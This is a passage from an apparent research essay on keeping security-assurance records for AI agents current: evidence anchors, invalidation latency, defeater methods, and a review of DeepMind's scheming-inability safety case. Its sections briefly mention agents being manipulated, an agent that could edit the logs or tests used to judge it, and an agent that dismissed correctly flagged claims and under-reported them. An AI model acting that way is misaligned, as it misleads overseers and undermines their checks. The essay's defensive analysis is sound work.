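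### Changes that raise no alarm

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) defines this kind of omission precisely. It studies coding agents that check a program against a reference version and return to the program weeks later, after the reference has changed, perhaps by a single number in a table. Every file is still there and the program still runs, but some of the earlier checks are no longer valid.

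EA-Graph is a memory for such checks. It links each claim to the exact values and pieces of logic that the agent consulted, and stores a fingerprint of each. These links are called anchors. When a fingerprint no longer matches, the claim loses its support. A claim's anchors are complete if:

**everything the behaviour depends on ⊆ everything the claim has anchors to**

If the behaviour depends on a table entry that has no anchor, a change to that entry raises no alarm. Hsu, Chi and Everett call this failure "indistinguishable from correct operation".

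They suggest finding missing anchors by comparing two independently made lists. Software extracts from the code everything a behaviour reads, and a log records everything the agent consulted when checking that behaviour. Anything on the first list but not the second needs an anchor. Several agents in their experiments made this comparison unprompted, and one found a shared piece of code that no earlier session had linked to a claim.

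Software cannot extract every assumption behind a security claim, because the claim has no source code to analyze. An operator can still look for missing assumptions by listing every tool, credential, approved domain and user group in the agent's settings and checking which ones no record mentions. If a Slack login appears in the settings but in no record, someone should check whether the claim depends on it.

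Hsu, Chi and Everett tested the memory on seven generated programs with 96 behaviours each. After changing the reference, they asked agents which earlier checks they could no longer rely on. Some agents had anchored records, some had prose notes of what had been checked and where, and some had nothing. With the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the median F1 score was 1.00 with anchors, 0.27 with notes and 0.29 with nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agents with anchors scored perfectly on all seven programs, but the others often did too, so that comparison was inconclusive.

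The result for the smaller model suggests that a record should include a saved copy of a token's permissions, not just a prose note such as "We reviewed the token's permissions in November." The copy is closer to an anchor because anyone can compare it with the current permissions. However, both kinds of record in the experiment were complete at the start, so the scores don't show how well anchors work when some are missing.

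EA-Graph also marks a claim "unprovable" if part of the reference has changed and the new content isn't available. An operator could use the same status when a supplier announces a change to its proxy without explaining it. The operator doesn't need to switch the agent off, since nothing shows that the protection has failed, but it should stop telling customers that the protection is in place.

### A constructed record for the credential claim

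The company, people, tests and dates in the record below are invented. The record continues the example of Alice's agent and uses the five assumptions derived earlier for the credential claim. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register, in which each piece of evidence has an owner, a review date and a list of events that invalidate it. Some of the record's fields come from that register.

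- Literal claim (P): The model never sees the Slack token in Alice's vault.
- Implied protection (Q): Someone who manipulates the agent can use Alice's Slack account only to read and post messages in the sales channel.
- Evidence for P: On 2 November 2026, testers searched everything the model received in 200 sessions and did not find the token.
- Owner of the record: Dana, who manages the company's agents
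- Next review: 1 February 2027, or after any change to the model, tools, token, proxy, vault or Slack's responses
- Remaining risk: A manipulated agent can still post a false message in the sales channel.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2 November | Owner | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The token permits only reading and posting messages. | A copy of the token's permissions | Slack administrator | The token works in every channel that Alice can open. | Mitigated by the proxy's rule in A2 |
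| A2. The proxy adds the token only to requests to Slack about the sales channel. | The proxy refused 40 test requests for other channels and sites. | Dana | A redirect could carry the token to another site. | Mitigated: the proxy does not follow redirects |
| A3. Slack's responses contain no credential for Alice's account. | A search of 500 responses found none. | Dana | A colleague could paste one into the channel. | Residual: the Slack administrator accepted it |
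| A4. Only Alice can start a session that uses her vault. | Bob tried and failed. | Login team | Anyone with the company's API key could name her vault. | Mitigated: only the login service holds the key |
| A5. The agent has no other login for Alice's account. | A search of its files and settings found none. | Dana | A settings file contained an old token. | Mitigated: Dana revoked it on 30 October |

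The doubt about A1 stays settled only while A2 holds. If Dana loosens the proxy's rule, the token's access to other channels becomes a problem again, even though the token hasn't changed. The status column has to mention A2, or a later reader will see that the doubt is settled and not check whether A2 still holds.

The next table, also constructed, applies six changes to this record one at a time.

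| Change | What it breaks | Is P still true? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider token scope: the administrator lets the token delete messages. | A1 | Yes |
| New tool: a developer adds a calendar tool with its own login to Alice's Slack account. | A5 | Yes |
| New approved domain: Dana lets the proxy send the token to a reporting site. | A2 | Yes, unless the site sends the token back |
| Model upgrade: the supplier replaces the model. | None of the five, but the evidence for P is stale | Probably |
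| Shared vault: the whole sales team can now start sessions with Alice's vault. | A4 | Yes |
| New response format: Slack's responses now include a fresh login token. | A3 | Yes, because it is a different token |

If Dana repeated only the search for the stored token, the test would probably pass after all six changes, even though five of them would remove the support for Q. After the change in the last row, a broader promise that no credential enters the model's context would become false.

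The model upgrade is the hardest row to fill in. It doesn't affect the copy of the token's permissions, but the 200 sessions used the old model, so Dana should repeat them. She should also check whether the record is missing an assumption, because a more capable model might do more damage with the same power to read and post. In their draft for banks, Hsu and colleagues say that a model change that can alter tested behaviour is normally enough to void a Profile, as is removing a critical control or adding new routes for agents to delegate to each other.

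### Evidence linkage and invalidation latency

In October 2026 Dykstra proposed two measures for testing whether such records work. Evidence linkage is whether people can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, explicit assumptions and a responsible person. Invalidation latency is how long the system takes to detect that an earlier understanding no longer applies.

Dykstra gives no formula for evidence linkage, but an auditor could count the claims that trace to evidence. When Alice's agent posts a message, the action relies on six claims: P and the five assumptions. If the report on the proxy's 40 test requests is missing, the auditor can trace only five of the six. Like the coverage of a log, this count leaves out claims that nobody wrote down.

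Latency is easier to calculate. In this constructed example, on Monday at 09:00 the Slack administrator gives the token permission to delete messages. The company's weekly comparison of permissions flags the change on Thursday at 15:00, 78 hours later.

**Monday 09:00 to Thursday 09:00 = 72 hours**

**Thursday 09:00 to Thursday 15:00 = 6 hours**

**Invalidation latency = 72 + 6 = 78 hours**

For those 78 hours, A1 was false, but Dana could still have shown a customer a tidy record with a current owner and evidence only two weeks old. The delay depends largely on how often the comparison runs. A change made at a random moment waits 84 hours on average, and 168 at most, for a weekly check, compared with an average of half an hour for an hourly one.

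The clock stops when the company recognises the problem, even if it hasn't fixed it yet. If the administrator removes the permission on Friday at 10:00, an attacker has had 97 hours to use it. Shajari's design shortens this exposure by checking authority again just before an action takes effect. If a trading agent's limit shrinks while an order is queued, the system rejects the order even though it was within the limit when the agent placed it.

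To measure latency, somebody has to know when the assumption broke. Dykstra suggests that auditors break assumptions on purpose, for example by changing a tool's permissions, altering a prompt or cutting off a source of monitoring data. They then watch whether the organisation identifies the affected claims, narrows the agent's authority where necessary and updates its list of remaining unknowns. An auditor should report the changes that nobody noticed as well as the average delay for those that were caught. If a company catches eight of ten changes within an hour and misses the other two, its average latency is under an hour only because the average leaves out the missed changes, so the figure alone makes its performance look better than it was.

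Dykstra reports no measurements and acknowledges that methods for detecting such changes "remain largely unspecified". The agent may also be able to edit the logs or tests that the record depends on. Dykstra therefore advises that an agent that proposes a change should not control the logging or the tests that people use to judge it.

### What software can check, and what false alarms cost

Software can detect most of the changes to Alice's agent by comparing its current setup with a saved copy. The comparison can cover the token's permissions, the lists of approved domains and tools, the people who can use the vault and the model version. Hsu and colleagues describe a tool for banks that would compare written policy with actual settings. If the policy specifies read-only access but the credential allows writing, the tool records the conflict, and a named owner has to resolve or accept it.

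Software would also notice a new field in Slack's responses, but a person may have to work out that the field contains a login token. People also have to decide whether a new permission exceeds what the task needs, whether the remaining risk is still acceptable, and whether the list of assumptions has a gap. A language model could be used for this work, but *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) points out that a model that audits other agents is vulnerable to the same drift and tool failures it is supposed to detect. The paper adds that outsiders may be unable to inspect the settings and permissions of a hosted agent, so an operator may depend on the supplier to announce changes.

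Expiry dates help with changes that leave no visible trace. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of revoking every Profile after a fixed number of days unless somebody reconfirms it. This limits how long a known assumption can be false without anyone looking at it, provided the person who renews the Profile checks the assumption.

An operator could avoid much of this judgment by re-examining every claim after every change, but that can create a lot of unnecessary work. In the EA-Graph study, flagging every behaviour that used a changed file would have marked about 88 of the 96 behaviours in each program, although only about 17 were affected. If each review took ten minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, the reviews would take nearly 15 hours, with about 12 of those spent on unaffected behaviours.

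False alarms also lead people to ignore alarms, as happened with Claude Code's permission prompts. Even accurate alarms can be ignored. In one of the 14 sessions with anchored records, the memory flagged exactly the right claims, but the agent convinced itself to dismiss most of them and reported only 22%.

Srivastava proposes matching the response to the change. The author of a record states how much each piece of evidence depends on each component, and the size of the change determines what happens next:

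| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If a record names no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so an author can't avoid work by leaving the field blank. Srivastava describes these settings as illustrative and hasn't tested them. He also points out that fifty patches may add up to a major change without ever triggering a retest, and suggests that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes.

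Sorting changes in this way has a cost too. In an example from Cho and Gupta, an agent that reconciles invoices has passed 12 checks, three of which concern tax. A new version of the tax software rounds numbers differently. If each check costs k and working out which ones to repeat costs h, then:

**cost of repeating everything = 12k**

**cost of repeating only the tax checks = 3k + h**

**saving = 9k − h**

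If a check takes one hour and the analysis takes four, the company saves five hours, but if the analysis takes ten, it loses an hour. If the new rounding also affects the audit log through an undocumented connection, the company saves the five hours by relying on a check that no longer applies.

Alice's agent has five assumptions, and testing them all takes perhaps an afternoon, so Dana should repeat every test after any change to permissions, tools or the proxy. A company with 500 such agents would have 2,500 assumptions to re-examine each time a shared component changed. It would have to choose which ones to re-examine, so it would depend much more on having correctly recorded which changes affect which assumptions.

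## Whether defeater methods find the missing assumptions

A record like Dana's can flag a change only if it already lists the assumption that the change breaks. Supporters of defeater methods say searching for doubts reveals such assumptions. Researchers have tested this on a particle collider, a car's cruise control and small drones, and six reviewers have tried it on an AI developer's safety case. None of these tests concerned a security claim about an AI agent.

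### What engineers found at CERN

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, reports the most thorough test. Four engineers used 12 public documents to build an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and they raised 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts reviewed the case and judged 104 of these relevant, including two that the engineers had dismissed. The experts also added one defeater and turned three of the engineers' claims into defeaters. By this count, the engineers had correctly identified 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%.

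The 108 doubts are only those that one group or the other thought of, so an assumption that nobody noticed wouldn't lower the score. The experts read the finished case before adding to it, so they may have overlooked the same things. Three of the engineers also worked for Critical Systems Labs, which specialises in assurance cases and had audited parts of the system before.

The case does contain a good example of a missing assumption. Evidence showed that the parts that absorb a discarded beam can withstand the heat of a beam of normal density. But the subsystem that discards the beam doesn't control its density, so the claim depended on something outside that subsystem. The engineers had each written about one subsystem and found dependencies like this in regular meetings. With an agent, the people who run the vault, the proxy and the Slack workspace may each know of an assumption the others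 have missed.

Defeater Cards have been tested much less, with two case studies and no user study. Besides the drone card, Gohar and colleagues wrote one for a circuit made of DNA. They report that the DNA card revealed assumptions about reaction speeds that were missing from the original argument. But the cards list flight trials and laboratory experiments as the sources of the two problems. In both cases, people found the defeater through testing and used the card to organise what they had learned.

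### Doubts that language models propose

*CoDefeater* (2024), an early experiment by the same research group, asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters that people had already listed for two cases, one about the Large Hadron Collider and one about a small drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of them, missed under 15%, and proposed five new ones. The defeaters it missed tended to challenge implicit assumptions, and defeaters of that kind matter most for a claim like "the model never sees a credential".

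Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, surveyed 14 works in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and concluded that none had demonstrated that the models were effective. A model that matches a published list may be reproducing its training data, and the examples were mostly small ones from academic papers. Some studies only asked the model questions. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked 22 questions about eliminative argumentation and graded the answers 1.40 on average, where 1 is totally correct and 5 is incorrect. A model could score that well without finding any flaws in a real case.

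In a 2024 study closer to practical use, Viger, Murphy and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 171 defeaters for the CERN case and for a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or errors. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), Viger reports that eight practitioners who used the tool added about 32% of its defeaters to their own cases. About 23% of the defeaters in that study were found only by people, and about 30% only by the model.

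### What counted as a good defeater

Two reviewers graded three parts of each of GPT-4's defeaters: what is wrong, where the problem is in the argument, and why it matters. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. About 52% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts, and about 5% could not be repaired.

A specific doubt can still be mistaken. One of GPT-4's defeaters was that the collider relies totally on its beam loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss. It scored 2 for "what" and "where", and 1 for "why". But this was at least an overstatement. According to Viger, Joyce and colleagues, the monitors are an additional layer, and other connected systems can have the beam discarded before the monitors detect a problem.

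The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers gave the same grade to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters (56%) on why they mattered. Since both reviewers gave mostly 2s, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six kappas was 0.44, for where the cruise control problems were.

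Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to grade defeaters automatically and reported an average F1 score of 0.84. That score compares its grades with both reviewers' grades together. Against one reviewer at a time, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It was also lenient, so a team couldn't rely on it to filter out weak defeaters. On test defeaters that the reviewers had mostly graded differently, it gave 169 of 184 parts the top grade, compared with 102 from one reviewer and 125 from the other.

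The defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues graded came from the 2024 study of GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so none of these figures is an upper limit on what they might find.

A better model would still need the right information. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), a paper on compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, says that most tools for generating assurance cases rely on the model's existing knowledge instead of the product's documents. The resulting arguments can be well formed but unsound. A model without access to the permissions on Alice's token can flag that they may be too broad, but it can't determine whether they are.

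### A review of an AI developer's argument

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so.

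The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike crash exceeds it, which is enough to cast doubt on the premise.

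They also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or included its tools, memory and guardrails. Readers of a security claim about an agent should check which is meant, because many of the assumptions concern the harness.

This is the best evidence that the method can find a missing assumption in an argument about AI. But it has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that experts using another method would have missed the same problems. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0.

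None of these studies measured whether a defeater method led to fewer security failures. They counted doubts, graded them or asked experts about them. Graydon and Lehman ask how much searching for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis, and whether a checklist of common defeaters would do as well. None of the studies compared defeater methods with threat modelling, in which a team lists what an attacker might try, though that would be the natural comparison for agents.

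### Incomplete lists and padded lists

Nobody can show that a list of defeaters is complete. Proponents of these methods accept this. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* says that the methods don't guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater.

A team can estimate how many doubts it has missed by having two people examine the agent separately. Suppose one person lists 12 doubts about Alice's agent and the other lists 10, with 8 on both lists, so they have 14 different doubts between them. The first person found 8 of the second's 10, or 80%. If the first person also found 80% of all the doubts, the total is 12 / 0.8 = 15, and one is missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that every doubt is equally easy to find. But both people are likely to overlook an assumption that everybody takes for granted, so they have probably missed more than one.

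An author may also pad the list with harmless doubts to look rigorous. Gohar and colleagues suggest drawing defeaters from logs and past failures, and having third parties assess the list. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. They would rank doubts by how much each could weaken the conclusion, how likely it is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve. These measures make padding harder, but if two experts barely agree on which defeaters are good, an outside assessor may not recognise a padded list. For a security claim, a more practical test is to ask what an attacker could do if each doubt were true. A doubt that would give an attacker nothing to exploit shouldn't count as evidence of rigour.

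### Paperwork and speed

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway, and the work had become largely a paperwork exercise. Gohar and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review when they warn that defeater analysis could also become a paperwork exercise.

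Size makes this worse. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). A record with five assumptions is much easier to read, but Dana could still renew it every quarter without repeating a test. The DeepMind review concludes that a safety case helps people understand risks only if the organisation uses it for that purpose and not as a compliance document. One sign of such use is that somebody has changed a setting or withdrawn a claim because of the record. Automation won't motivate an organisation to use the record this way. Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the hard part of the work, and that tools that write the argument may tempt people to think less.

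The work is also slow. The CERN case took 91.9 workdays, and the DeepMind review took about four months of one person's time. Viger, Joyce and colleagues call their effort negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection system. That comparison doesn't help a company that changes its agent every week.

A better reply is that most claims about agents are far smaller. The CERN engineers spent just under one workday per defeater, including the time to learn how the machine worked. At that rate, a first search for the five doubts in Alice's record would take less than a week. The DeepMind reviewers also found grounds very early for rejecting the case, and say they could have sent it back then if they had been in closer contact. They leave open whether a full review can go faster.

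Repeating the search after each update is harder. Viger reports that in preliminary tests, language models identified the affected parts of a case well when the update was highly constrained, such as replacing every instance of one standard argument with another. An agent's weekly changes are rarely that constrained. Automatically comparing settings can cover the assumptions already listed, but the search for new ones will usually lag behind changes to the product.

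### Narrower permissions instead of records

The most serious objection is that a better design removes assumptions that documentation would only record. Suppose Alice's agent only needs to summarise the sales channel. The company could give it its own Slack account that can only read that channel. The agent would no longer use Alice's token, so a manipulated agent couldn't post a false message as her, and it wouldn't matter whether the proxy's rules kept her token out of other channels. These protections would work even if Dana never opened her record again, and no attacker could exploit the days between a change and its discovery.

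The evidence also favours this objection. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, network isolation nearly eliminated successful attacks, and no defeater method has a comparable result. If a company has one free week and its agent's token can delete records, it should spend the week restricting the token's permissions.

Searching for defeaters overlaps with changing the design. Gohar and colleagues list design changes among the ways to mitigate a defeater, so the search can show a team which permission to narrow. A team that already knows which permission is too broad should narrow it first, then document what remains.

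Some assumptions will remain, because a narrow design still depends on its configuration. The new Slack account is safe only while it belongs to one channel. An administrator might add it to the finance channel for a single report and forget to remove it. The company could still truthfully say that the agent has its own read-only account, but anyone who manipulated the agent could read the finance team's messages. A one-line record that names the account's channel membership as an assumption, with an owner and a daily automatic check, would bring the change to somebody's attention.
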